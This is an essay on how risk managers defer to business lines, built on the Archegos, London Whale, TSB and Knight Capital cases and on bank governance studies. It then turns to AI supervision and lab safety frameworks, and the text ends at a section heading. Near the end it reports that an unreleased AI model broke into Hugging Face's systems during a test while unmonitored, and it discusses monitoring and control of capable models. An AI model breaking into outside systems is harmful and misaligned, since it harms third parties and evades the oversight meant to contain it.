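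In February 2020 the head of Prime Services Risk died in an accident. The business replaced him with a sales manager who had looked after Archegos for several years and had never held a risk job. Archegos went far over both limits that year. In April, Credit Risk Management asked whether the business was still comfortable with the margins, and the business said it was. In late August the new head of Prime Services Risk proposed testing Archegos against a milder crash scenario, a 20% fall in developed markets, partly because this would help with the breaches. Credit Risk Management agreed, but even under the milder scenario Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. Silicon Valley Bank later dealt with a breach in a similar way, by changing an assumption. At JPMorgan Chase, a new risk model had the same effect before the bank's "London Whale" trading losses of 2012.

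Some risk staff were worried. On 3 September the credit analyst who covered Archegos wrote to his supervisor that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left Prime Services Risk, and that "a salesperson learning the role" was running it. The supervisor agreed that the team wasn't managing the risk properly. When the two pressed Prime Services Risk again, the team said it was making progress.

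### What the oversight committee heard and decided

Credit Suisse had just set up a committee for cases like this one. In March 2020 the bank had lost $214 million on a fund called Malachite, from which it had earned less than $7 million in six years. The new Counterparty Oversight Committee was supposed to review clients whose revenue was low relative to the risk they posed, and to decide what to do about them. The investment bank's CRO and chief operating officer co-chaired it, and its members included the head of equities, the head of Prime Services Risk and senior credit officers. The committee met about once a month for 90 minutes and usually discussed four or five clients.

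Credit Risk Management put Archegos on the agenda of the first meeting, on 29 September 2020. The members had a page about it, and such pages typically reached them in the 24 hours before a meeting. It showed a simulated crash loss of $921 million and revenue of $9.7 million so far that year, and it mentioned heavy borrowing, volatile results and the insider trading case that Hwang's previous firm had settled in 2012. The head of Prime Services Risk said that the two risk teams had already agreed on four steps. New trades would need higher margins, Archegos had moved $500 million of hard-to-sell shares elsewhere, and the bank would discuss extra margin for one-sided bets. The swaps would also move to another Credit Suisse company with a higher limit, which would deal with a breach without reducing the group's risk.

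Credit Risk Management knew how closely Archegos's holdings at other banks matched those at Credit Suisse, but the lawyers found no sign that anyone told the committee. Because of this overlap, several banks might have to sell the same shares at once in a crisis. The committee decided that Credit Risk Management should report any changes and that members would discuss Archegos again at some future meeting. It set no deadline for ending the breaches. The minutes also include a request for a comparison between the margin Archegos had posted and what the standard rules would require. Nobody produced the comparison, and the staff involved later did not remember the request.

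Three days later, Credit Risk Management asked for a higher limit on Archegos at the British company that held the swaps, warning that a sudden rise in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". This is the clearest sign of deference in the case, because the risk function was now making the business's argument. The committee's co-chair, who was also CRO of the British company, approved the request. He approved an extension at the end of November after speaking to the head of equities. When the swaps moved to the new company in December, they immediately exceeded that company's higher limit too.

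In its annual review in January 2021, Credit Risk Management lowered Archegos's credit rating and recommended raising its potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guideline for clients with that rating was $10 million. Archegos's exposure was then about $46 million, which breached the existing limit but would have fallen within the new one. By 21 January, the exposure had risen to $213 million. The co-chair still approved the $50 million limit in February.

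That month, engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if the bank applied the dynamic margin rules from Archegos's other account to the swaps. The lawyers found no evidence that the head of Prime Services Risk passed this figure on to Credit Risk Management. He asked for less strict rules, which would require about $1.3 billion, and the bank sent Archegos a proposal on 24 February. Credit Risk Management had separately suggested requesting $1 billion of extra margin. The business said this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The business requested $750 million and got $500 million, most of which was money Archegos already kept at the bank.

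The committee next discussed Archegos on 8 March 2021. Members learned that its swap positions came to $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client. They decided to move Archegos to dynamic margin "within the next couple of weeks", and to ask for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. The minutes recorded the head of Prime Services Risk as responsible and April as the target date. The $250 million was less than a fifth of what the bank's own proposal from two weeks earlier would have required.

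Archegos ignored the proposal and cancelled three calls about it at the last minute. Between 11 and 19 March it withdrew $2.4 billion of its gains, and both risk teams approved the payments. On 12 March the bank renewed $13 billion of Archegos's positions for two years, mostly at the old 7.5% margin, apparently by mistake. Then the shares fell. On the evening of 24 March, Archegos told the bank that it could not pay the next day's margin call. The head of the investment bank and the group's CRO heard about the problem that evening, and neither could recall hearing about it earlier. Credit Suisse declared Archegos in default on 26 March.

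### Where someone could have stopped it

| Date | Warning at the time | Who could have acted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure at ten times its limit; Archegos's capital down from $3.5 billion to $2 billion in two months | The business, by using its contractual right to end the swaps after such a fall |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure at 25 times its limit, simulated crash loss at more than three times | Credit Risk Management, by refusing the milder test |
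| 29 September 2020 | Simulated crash loss of $921 million against a limit of $250 million | Any committee member, by asking for a deadline or a halt to new positions |
| October and November 2020 | Exposure at about twice the British company's limit in October, with no material change by late November | The committee's co-chair, by refusing the higher limit |
| February 2021 | Lower credit rating, rising exposure | The co-chair, by refusing to raise the limit again |
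| 8 March 2021 | Positions four times those of the next-largest client | Any committee member, by insisting on the full $1.3 billion or by telling the group's CRO |
| 11 to 19 March 2021 | Archegos withdrawing cash while ignoring the margin proposal | Both risk teams, by calling for more margin at three days' notice |

Acting early would have been much easier. Archegos's total holdings at Credit Suisse were worth about $9.5 billion at the start of September and $21 billion by March, when a demand for $3 billion might have set off the collapse that everyone wanted to avoid. In September, the most likely downside was that Archegos would take its business elsewhere. That business brought in about $16 million in 2020, so earning back the loss at that rate would have taken more than 340 years.

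Deference explains only part of this. Credit Suisse's report says that Archegos probably deceived the bank about the size of its positions. The model for potential exposure had changed in January 2020 and produced some plainly wrong numbers, so staff had reason to doubt it, though the simulated crash losses gave similar results. The risk function had also lost 37 of its 94 managing directors in about two years. In October 2020 internal auditors found about 1,000 open breaches of limits across the bank's trading clients, many of them months old, so Archegos was not the only client with long-running breaches.

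But the risk staff had the information and formal powers they needed. The committee's mandate included deciding how to reduce the risk from a client. Yet one member told the lawyers it had no "teeth", and others remembered "collegial" discussions in which nobody seemed to challenge the business. Dynamic margin wasn't especially hard to introduce either. Credit Suisse had moved four clients to it in the six months before the default, and moved 195 in the 90 days afterwards.

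The investigation commissioned by the bank's directors says little about what people above the committee should have known. *Risk.net*'s *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that US rules require the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review quarterly reports on its risks, a requirement the lawyers don't mention. The chief executive of the two British companies that held the swaps was also the whole bank's finance chief and sat on its senior risk committee. If he read such reports, the warnings reached higher levels of the bank than the published account suggests.

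### Loans that needed a risk manager's approval

Researchers can't observe the doubts that risk managers keep to themselves, so they measure deference indirectly, by testing whether banks make fewer bad loans or lose less when risk staff have more authority, more pay or better access to directors. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) has by far the strongest design. It covers about 75,000 mortgage applications at a single bank where a fixed rule decided which loans needed a risk manager's approval. That approval cut defaults by more than half.

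In an earlier draft, Berg (2014) describes the rule that a large European bank used to decide which loans needed a risk manager's approval. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent and risk managers a fixed salary. When too many borrowers defaulted, people at the bank blamed risk management. A computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 12 and compared the size of the loan with the value of the home. Loan officers could approve safer combinations of the two measures themselves, but had to send riskier ones to a risk manager, who made the final decision from the documents without speaking to the borrower.

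Until April 2009, only loans for more than the home's value needed this approval. In May 2009 the bank extended the rule, mainly to loans for 90% to 100% of the home's value where the borrower had a rating of 6, 7 or 8. After the change, 4.36% of loans of that size to borrowers rated 5 defaulted within two years, compared with 2.54% of those to borrowers rated 6, a worse rating. There was no such drop between 5 and 6 before the change. After allowing for the normal rise in defaults as ratings get worse, Berg estimated that a risk manager's approval cut the odds of default by about two-thirds.

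He also compared loans before and after May 2009. The odds of default fell by almost 60% more for loans that newly needed approval than for loans whose treatment hadn't changed. The drop came suddenly in May, so a gradual economic recovery can't explain it. Some loan officers tried to avoid a review by adjusting the figures they entered. Berg could see the figures they first typed, and when he used those to work out which loans should have gone to a risk manager, the estimated effect shrank only from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

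A risk manager could of course prevent every default by rejecting everyone. These risk managers had an informal commitment to accept a certain share of applications, and they accepted about 80%. Suppose 5% of the applicants would have defaulted without a review, and 2.5% of those who got through the review did. If rejections account for the whole difference, the rejected fifth must have been very risky:

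(0.8 × 2.5%) + (0.2 × 15%) = 5%

A default rate of 15% over two years is about 7.5% a year. The bank expected to recover roughly 69% of what it was owed on defaulted loans of this kind, so it would have lost about 2.3% a year on the rejected loans. Its profit margin was only about 1%, so turning these borrowers away made sense.

It is less clear why the reviews worked. Berg credits the opposing incentives. In slides for a Chicago conference, Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the church official who argued against making someone a saint. That official knew no more than anyone else but had a different job, and because everyone prepared for his objections, candidates rarely failed. Reviews helped as much with experienced loan officers' applications as with beginners', which counts against the idea that risk managers simply caught beginners' mistakes. DeYoung (2014), in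 *Session on "Risk Management"*, considered the results large and robust but wanted to know more about what explained them. His doubt seems fair, because the rule changed whether a second person had to approve the loan but not anyone's pay, so the study can't separate the effect of a risk manager's incentives from that of a careful second reading.

The benefits of the reviews at this bank evidently outweighed any harm from controlling staff, although earlier research gave reasons to expect the reviews to fail. Berg cites experiments by Falk and Kosfeld in which people made less effort when someone controlled them, and a study by Brown and colleagues in which loan officers responded to risk controls by inflating their own judgements of borrowers.

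The rule also made it hard for risk managers to defer by doing nothing, since a loan could not go ahead without their approval. Credit Suisse had a similar rule on paper, which required Credit Risk Management to approve any trade that would take Archegos over its potential exposure limit. But the traders didn't check the limit before trading, so the exposure grew unless somebody stepped in. Risk managers at the mortgage bank also had far less to lose by refusing. The average loan that needed approval was €139,000, and no risk manager's career was likely to depend on one. A veto may well achieve less when using it means losing a client that the head of equities wants to keep.

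### The CRO's standing, pay and reporting line

Ellul and Yerramilli asked whether banks with more powerful risk functions took less risk. They collected information on the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies and combined five facts about each into an index:

- whether the bank had a CRO
- whether the CRO was among its five highest-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
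- whether the directors who oversaw risk had banking experience
- how often those directors met

The index includes the CRO's pay as a sign of rank. The heads of business lines probably can't easily ignore a CRO who earns nearly as much as the chief executive.

Banks that scored high on the index in 2006 held fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. From 2000 to 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's index was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk the following year. If both measures follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a bank moving from the middle of the index to the top sixth, and from average tail risk to lower tail risk than about 73% of banks. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on the stock market's worst days, not the bank's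 own, so their result concerns losses when markets as a whole are in trouble.

Stulz and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit in 2007 and 2008 from merely having a risk committee. The two findings are consistent if the power of the people overseeing risk matters more than whether a committee exists. But the index can't separate the effects of its five parts, two of which concern directors.

In a 2009 study of mortgage lenders, Keys and colleagues measured a risk manager's power by pay alone, as a share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli report that the study found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders where this share was higher. High pay may give risk managers authority, or it may attract more capable ones. It also gives them more to lose by annoying the chief executive. The kind of pay presumably matters too, since a large bonus tied to profits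 could lead a risk manager to act more like the CROs who promoted derivatives.

The evidence on reporting lines is the weakest. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared US banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. With other characteristics held equal, banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than banks with neither reporting line, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. These differences are very large, since the average bank in this part of the sample lost 26%. But only seven of the 85 banks had a CRO who reported to the board, and only six had one reporting to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 70 points better for an unrelated reason, the group's average would have risen by 10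 points.

Aebi and colleagues also found that having the CRO on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse, unless the committee met often. In one estimate, returns were 31 points lower at banks with a committee but about 5 points higher for each meeting it held that year, so these banks did better than those without a committee only if it met more than six times. The average committee met about four times. Here too, worried boards may simply have met more often.

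### Is a strong risk function only a sign of caution?

A cautious board might pay its CRO well, listen to bad news and also avoid risky loans. The strong risk function would then result from the bank's caution rather than cause it, and a reckless bank that copied the function would stay reckless. This objection applies much more to some of the four findings than to others, and the findings appear in order of the strength of their study designs.

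| Finding | What it compares | Could the bank's caution explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Berg: required approval reduces defaults | Similar loans at one bank, on either side of a threshold and before and after it moved | Hardly, since the same bank made all the loans |
| Ellul and Yerramilli: stronger risk functions go with lower tail risk | Each bank with itself in other years | Yes, if the bank's attitude changed |
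| Keys and colleagues: higher relative pay goes with fewer defaults | Different lenders | Yes |
| Aebi and colleagues: reporting to the board goes with better crisis returns | Different banks, very few of them with either reporting line | Yes, and so could chance |

Only Ellul and Yerramilli provide causal evidence. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out other causes. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. If one bank always has a strong risk function and low risk, and another always has a weak one and high risk, the difference between them doesn't affect the estimate. The estimate depends on whether a bank's risk fell after its own risk management index rose.

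But a bank's attitude can change. A new chief executive who arrives after a bad year might raise the CRO's pay and cut back trading in the same month. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli also predicted each bank's current index from its risk and other characteristics at least three years earlier, and used the prediction in place of the actual index. The predicted index was still linked to lower risk. This method works if those earlier characteristics affect today's risk only through the risk function and the other factors in the study, but a change of attitude can easily last longer than three years. The bias could also go the other way. Banks in riskier businesses may build stronger risk functions because they need them, which would hide some of the benefit.

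The Federal Reserve's rule forced four banks to appoint a CRO, and their risk did not fall. This gives the objection some support, although the study of those banks did not measure how much power the new CROs had.

Caution and a strong risk function may also depend on each other. A cautious board still needs someone to refuse risky trades, and at Credit Suisse the cautious people were analysts whose superiors gave them little support. A board that wants less deference has good evidence for requiring the risk function to approve deals in advance, at least for numerous, individually small decisions. Paying the CRO more, or having the CRO report to the board, costs little and may help, but a board that still rewards growth regardless of risk shouldn't expect the results that Ellul and Yerramilli found.

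## Technology that changes faster than the committee meets

The bank Berg studied needed only one review per loan, because a mortgage doesn't change after approval. The lending assistant changes most days, so a committee's control over it depends on how soon members hear about each change.

### How long a change waits for a hearing

Suppose a board risk committee meets once a quarter, every 91 days, and its papers close 14 days before each meeting. A change that arises just before the deadline waits 14 days for a hearing, and one that arises just after it waits 105. If changes are equally likely on any day:

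Average wait = (91 ÷ 2) + 14 ≈ 60 days

Now suppose the supplier updates its language model every six weeks, or 42 days. The committee will discuss an outdated version whenever the wait is longer than that:

Chance that the model has changed again by the meeting = (105 − 42) ÷ 91 ≈ 69%

In about 23% of cases, the technology will have changed twice before the committee discusses it. With monthly meetings and the same deadline for papers, the average wait falls to 29 days, and the chance of a second change falls to about 7%. The deadline accounts for nearly half of the remaining wait, so reducing it to three days would shorten the wait almost as much as meeting every week.

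A monthly committee could therefore keep up with one supplier's updates. But a bank with 60 such systems would have about 520 updates a year, or 43 per meeting, which allows about two minutes for each in a 90-minute meeting. This count excludes the lending team's own rewrites of the assistant's instructions, which no committee could review one by one.

Waiting also does more harm when the risk is growing. According to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a portfolio of credit derivatives at JPMorgan Chase grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter of 2012. A portfolio growing at that pace doubles in about 60 days, which is the average wait for a quarterly committee.

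### JPMorgan's new measure of risk

The portfolio belonged to JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its positions were so large that traders at other firms nicknamed one of the people running it the London Whale. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on the portfolio in 2012. A JPMorgan management task force and the Senate subcommittee each published a report on the loss in early 2013.

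The investment office had a limit of $95 million on its daily value-at-risk, measured here at 95 days out of 100. In January 2012 it went over that limit and took the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised the second limit, because managers expected a new model to produce a lower figure for the investment office, as JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledges. The new model came into use at the end of the month. For 27 January, the Senate subcommittee reported, the two models gave very different results for the same positions:

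| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | $132 million | $66 million |
| Limit | $95 million | $95 million |
| Share of the limit used | 139% | 69% |

The breach disappeared although the office had sold nothing. If the bank had scaled the limit down in proportion, to $47.5 million, the office would still have been at 139% of it. If the new model was more accurate, directors might have had good reason to choose a figure between that and the old limit. They would then have been deciding openly how much risk to accept, but instead a technical approval gave the traders room to expand.

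The new model also contained a mistake. The task force found that staff ran it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided a change in prices by the sum of the old and new values when the designer had meant to use their average. If a price rises from 100 to 110:

Intended calculation: 10 ÷ 105 ≈ 9.5%

Actual calculation: 10 ÷ 210 ≈ 4.8%

This error halves the measured movement, which makes the portfolio look less volatile than it is. The bank's independent model reviewers had approved the model without finding the error. The task force thought the reviewers had hurried because the investment office wanted a quick answer, and may have overlooked practical flaws as a result. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its figure for the office's average first-quarter value-at-risk from $67 million to $129 million.

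The bank already calculated these figures every day, so measuring more often would not have helped. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, nearly three a day. Another measure, which estimated severe losses over a year, reached $6.3 billion in late February, very close to the eventual loss, but a risk manager in the investment office dismissed it as "garbage". The task force found that the office's own risk committee had met only three times in 2011 and that nobody from outside the office regularly attended.

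In its July 2012 update, JPMorgan Chase described the office's judgement, execution and escalation as poor, and admitted that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio became more complex. The model change made this worse but may not have been decisive, because managers had raised a limit in response to the January breach and might have raised it again under the old model. According to its filing on remedies, the bank later changed how it governed models, how it organised the risk function and how that function dealt with the board.

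### TSB's migration date

The board of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, met repeatedly in the last two weeks before a major change to the bank's computer systems, but the schedule left almost no time to examine the evidence.

TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 and still used Lloyds' systems, under a contract it could continue until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in March 2015 and wanted to move it onto a new version of Sabadell's platform by the end of 2017. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the platform. It relied on 85 other companies to do so, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Managing migration and go live risk* (2023). Once TSB had moved its customers' data, it could not realistically go back.

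The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the planning as "right-to-left", meaning that managers started from the target date and worked backwards. On 20 September 2017 TSB decided that it could not meet the first target date of 5 November, and nine days later it announced that the migration would take place in the first quarter of 2018. The board did not approve the new plan until 24 October. An obvious question for the directors was why a programme that had been late from the start should meet a date announced before the plan was finished. The regulator found that TSB had not adequately investigated the technical causes of the first delay.

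The new plan depended on thorough testing, but the work soon fell behind again, and TSB departed from its own testing principles to meet the date. The platform ran in two data centres at once so customers could still use the bank if one failed. TSB had intended to test both together. In the final weeks SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's technology staff agreed informally, without recording the decision. They considered the matter purely technical and did not take it to the Migration Testing Forum, TSB's committee for such decisions. After the migration, inconsistent settings in the two centres cut off customers who were using the app and the website.

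The board's last decisions came quickly:

| April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 April | SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform was ready, with some tests unfinished |
| 10 April | The board approved a formal notice to Lloyds that committed TSB to leaving its systems |
| 17 April, afternoon | TSB received the final report on how the platform performed under load |
| 18 April | The board considered a 972-page memo on readiness and set up a subcommittee to authorise the migration |
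| 19 April | The subcommittee authorised a team of executives to begin |
| 20 April | The executives began moving the data |
| 22 April | The subcommittee authorised them to finish |

The memo would take 32 hours to read at two minutes a page. Approval was formally given in stages, but with little time between them to learn anything that could have changed the decision. Technology's Legal Edge suggests a "cooling down" period between the end of testing and the final decision, which would have delayed TSB by some days and given directors a chance to read the test report.

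TSB's regular reviews had a similar weakness. A committee reviewed the programme's 22 main risks every month, yet the list did not change between December 2016 and the migration 16 months later. The list never explicitly included the risk that SABIS would perform badly. Some reviews by the risk and audit staff covered conditions only on a particular date, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found no sign that the board had specifically discussed this limitation at crucial moments.

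The failures affected all 550 of TSB's branches and its telephone and online services. TSB received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). The two regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million. TSB's board asked the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and the firm concluded that the system was "neither stable nor complete". Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* also quotes the firm's view that the board asked some pertinent questions but missed certain "common sense challenges". Williams (2019), in *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*, reports that the firm found the head of technology had failed to alert the bank's management to problems.

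That executive was Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, who had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) imposed a penalty of £81,620 on him, after a discount for settling. He had told the board in one paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's letter, but the board's papers did not include the letter. Parts of it described intentions or expectations rather than completed work. Abarca had also not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems in each of the earlier, smaller launches. The regulator noted in his favour that he had been instrumental in postponing the first date.

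Abarca was the named owner of the risk that the migration would make TSB's services unstable. This gave the regulator someone to hold responsible afterwards, but it didn't bring the untested data centre to the board's attention. A named owner can escalate a problem only if he recognises it, and the technology staff hadn't recognised this one.

TSB (2019) disputed parts of the lawyers' account. The board said it had relied on nine successful rehearsals and early launches, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from executives and suppliers. Outside experts had also called the programme's governance rigorous. These points count against the idea that directors approved the migration without scrutiny. But the pilot group was equal to about 0.03% of the bank's customers, too few to show how the platform would cope with all of them. The early launches that TSB counted as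 successes had also led to slow recoveries and missed service targets, which the bank blamed on an immature platform that it said would improve by April.

### Acting between meetings

A committee that can't examine every change can decide in advance what should happen between meetings. It can set limits that trigger action automatically, approve a system in stages, authorize someone to stop the system immediately, require continuous monitoring, or require a new approval after a material change.

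Automatic limits take effect fastest. The lending committee could have the software send employees all questions about costs as soon as the weekly check finds too many errors. This would occasionally result in a false alarm. Suppose staff check 10,000 conversations a week and errors occur independently. An assistant that works properly averages 0.5 errors per 10,000 conversations, and a faulty one averages four.

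| Errors in a week that trigger a stop | False stops a year with the healthy assistant | Chance of stopping the faulty one in its first week |
|---|---|---|
| Two | About 5 | 91% |
| Three | Fewer than 1 | 76% |

A committee can choose between these settings calmly before a launch depends on the choice. The best evidence for automatic limits is indirect. At Berg's bank, crossing the threshold automatically held up a loan, and defaults fell. At Credit Suisse and JPMorgan, a breach mainly produced a message, and positions kept growing. These were very different businesses, so we can't tell how much of the difference in outcomes came from the limits. The London Whale case also shows how someone could get around an automatic limit by changing the way risk is measured. Anyone who wants to change the measure should have to run the old and new versions side by side, and someone outside the business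 line should decide whether the limit changes too.

Approval in stages limits the damage from whatever the tests have missed. If a hidden fault in the assistant costs the bank $50 per customer, finding it among the first 2,000 customers costs $100,000, while finding it among 200,000 costs $10 million. Going through two intermediate stages might delay the full launch by two months, at $400,000 of lost revenue a month. The stages are worth the delay if the chance of a fault that the first one would expose is above about 8%:

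$800,000 ÷ ($10 million − $100,000) ≈ 8%

Computer Weekly quotes IBM's description of a bank that ran several trial migrations, reversed them and fixed the problems. The bank then opened the new system to the programme's own members, staff and selected groups of customers before the full launch. IBM sells this kind of work and gave only one example, so this is weak evidence that the method works. TSB also used stages but benefited much less. Stages help only if the committee has said beforehand what result would stop the next one, and if the pilot can reveal the faults, some of which appear only when millions of people log in at once.

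Some technology failures happen too quickly for a committee to meet and respond. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. During the crisis, employees removed the new code from the seven working servers, which increased the losses.

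Delegated stop authority would let an employee on duty switch a system off without asking a committee. Its main cost is the business lost when she responds to a false alarm. At the rate above, a day without the assistant would cost about $13,000. If a real fault would cost $200,000 a day, she should stop the assistant whenever she thinks the chance of one is more than about 7%. Most of her stops will therefore be false alarms even when she follows this rule, and she will hesitate if her manager treats each one as a mistake. Knight's losses are evidence of what happens without a reliable way to stop, but they don't show that a person with the authority would have used it well. Rehearsal also matters, and TSB had not adequately practised with SABIS and its subcontractors how to recover from a large failure.

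Continuous monitoring helps people find problems sooner. In a presentation to TSB's board a week after the migration, IBM (2018) recommended basing the search for causes more firmly on tests and data from the live system. IBM had worked for only three days and described its findings as early hypotheses. Monitoring requires spending on tools and staff, and too many alerts can lead people to ignore them, as JPMorgan's 330 breaches suggest. It also detects only what somebody chose to measure. For example, the weekly count of wrong loan costs would not detect an assistant that gave correct prices but discouraged some customers from applying.

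Re-approval after a material change deals most directly with an outdated vote, but a sponsor who wants to avoid the committee can split one large change into twenty small ones. Small changes add up even when sponsors are honest. If each week's rewrites add 0.1 errors per 10,000 conversations, no single week will look alarming, but after ten weeks the rate will have risen by 1 error per 10,000, which is the assistant's entire limit. Staff should therefore compare each new version with the one the committee approved, not only with last week's. Re-approval also means repeated testing and a queue of changes, and urgent repairs need a quicker route. There is little direct evidence that re-approval makes banks safer, and JPMorgan's faulty risk model had passed an independent review.

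Limits and stop authority contain harm as it happens. Re-approval and stages are better suited to a decision like TSB's, which nobody could reverse once the data had moved. A slow committee can still be useful if it spends its meetings on these rules and on checking whether people followed them, and leaves most individual updates to staff with clear instructions.

### What supervisors expect of banks that use AI

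Supervisors in four countries have approached these questions differently, and Singapore's comes closest to asking for a cross-functional committee. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Institutions with material risks from AI would assign oversight of those risks to a new or existing cross-functional committee. Firms would also keep a list of their AI systems and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they depend on it. Controls would cover a system's whole life, including monitoring and changes after launch. A committee could at least use the list to see how many systems are changing between its meetings.

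Britain relies mainly on rules that were not written for AI. Its principles for managing model risk, in force since May 2024, cover AI models at the banks they apply to. Under these principles, a senior manager should be responsible for the overall framework. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it doesn't plan separate rules for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach as too passive and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what senior managers must do to meet their duties when AI harms customers. Abarca's case at TSB shows why that explanation matters, because the case depended on how much checking was reasonable before he relied on a supplier's word. A bank that uses an outside company's language model faces the same question each time the model is updated.

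Australia also emphasizes operations. An APRA standard in force since July 2025 makes boards ultimately accountable for operational risk, including risk from important suppliers. Institutions must set limits in advance on how much disruption to a critical service they could tolerate, and tell APRA within 24 hours if a disruption exceeds them. JPMorgan Chase's published escalation routes mostly lack such fixed thresholds and deadlines. The rule would apply if AI brought down a critical service, but probably not if the lending assistant stayed online and quoted the wrong prices. The markets regulator, ASIC, reviewed 23 financial firms in 2024 and warned that some were adopting AI faster than they were updating their governance.

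American banks have the least official direction, because the April 2026 guidance on models doesn't cover systems like the lending assistant. That guidance calls for a new review when a model changes materially. Excluding these systems avoids setting rules that could soon be outdated, but it leaves each bank to decide which updates to review again.

In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that 84% of the firms they surveyed had a person accountable for their approach to AI. Accountability was often split, with most firms listing three or more people or bodies. Nearly half of the surveyed firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while about a third claimed a complete understanding. The regulators linked this partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers.

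Firms gave these answers about themselves in 2024, before AI agents could do as much as they can now. Three accountable people may divide the work sensibly, with one responsible for the product, one for the model and one for the supplier, or each may expect another to act when the supplier's update arrives outside working hours. The 84% figure doesn't show which of these happens. A person accountable for the whole framework may also lack the authority to switch off a particular system.

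## The bodies that oversee safety at AI labs

At the companies that build the most advanced AI models, the business lines are the product and research groups that want a model released. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have each published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Executives or other senior staff normally make that decision at all five. Only OpenAI appears to have a board committee with an announced power to hold back a particular model.

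### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities that a lab tests for and the safeguards it requires at each level. A capability threshold is the point at which the lab must apply stronger safeguards. Like a bank setting its risk appetite, a lab chooses its thresholds before it knows which product will reach them. But a bank can express many of its limits in dollars, while labs mostly have to describe in words what a model might help someone do.

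OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the company's two risk thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if nobody plans to release it.

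In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical, because of its skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Such definitions leave a lot of discretion to the people who decide whether a model has reached a threshold. If a model breaks into three of 20 well-protected systems in a test, they have to judge whether three counts as "many". The testers may also have given the model poor tools or only a day on each system, in which case a failure is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

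The other labs face the same difficulty, though they use different terms. Anthropic ties its safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind ties its own to Critical Capability Levels in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Meta's 2025 framework was based on whether a model would let someone cause a specific catastrophe that they otherwise couldn't. Microsoft's framework rated models from low to critical risk and allowed release only if safeguards reduced the risk to low or medium.

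Competition can also weaken the requirements. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its own, as long as it announces the change. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it weakened its earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, partly because it thought a pause by one company would achieve little if others carried on. That may be true, but Credit Suisse also lowered the margin it required from Archegos after hearing that another bank offered better terms.

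OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that staff switch on only for models they believe are dangerous fails when they underestimate a model. OpenAI now requires continuous monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. No committee could meet that quickly, so the employees on duty need authority to act on the alert.

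### Who recommends and who decides at OpenAI

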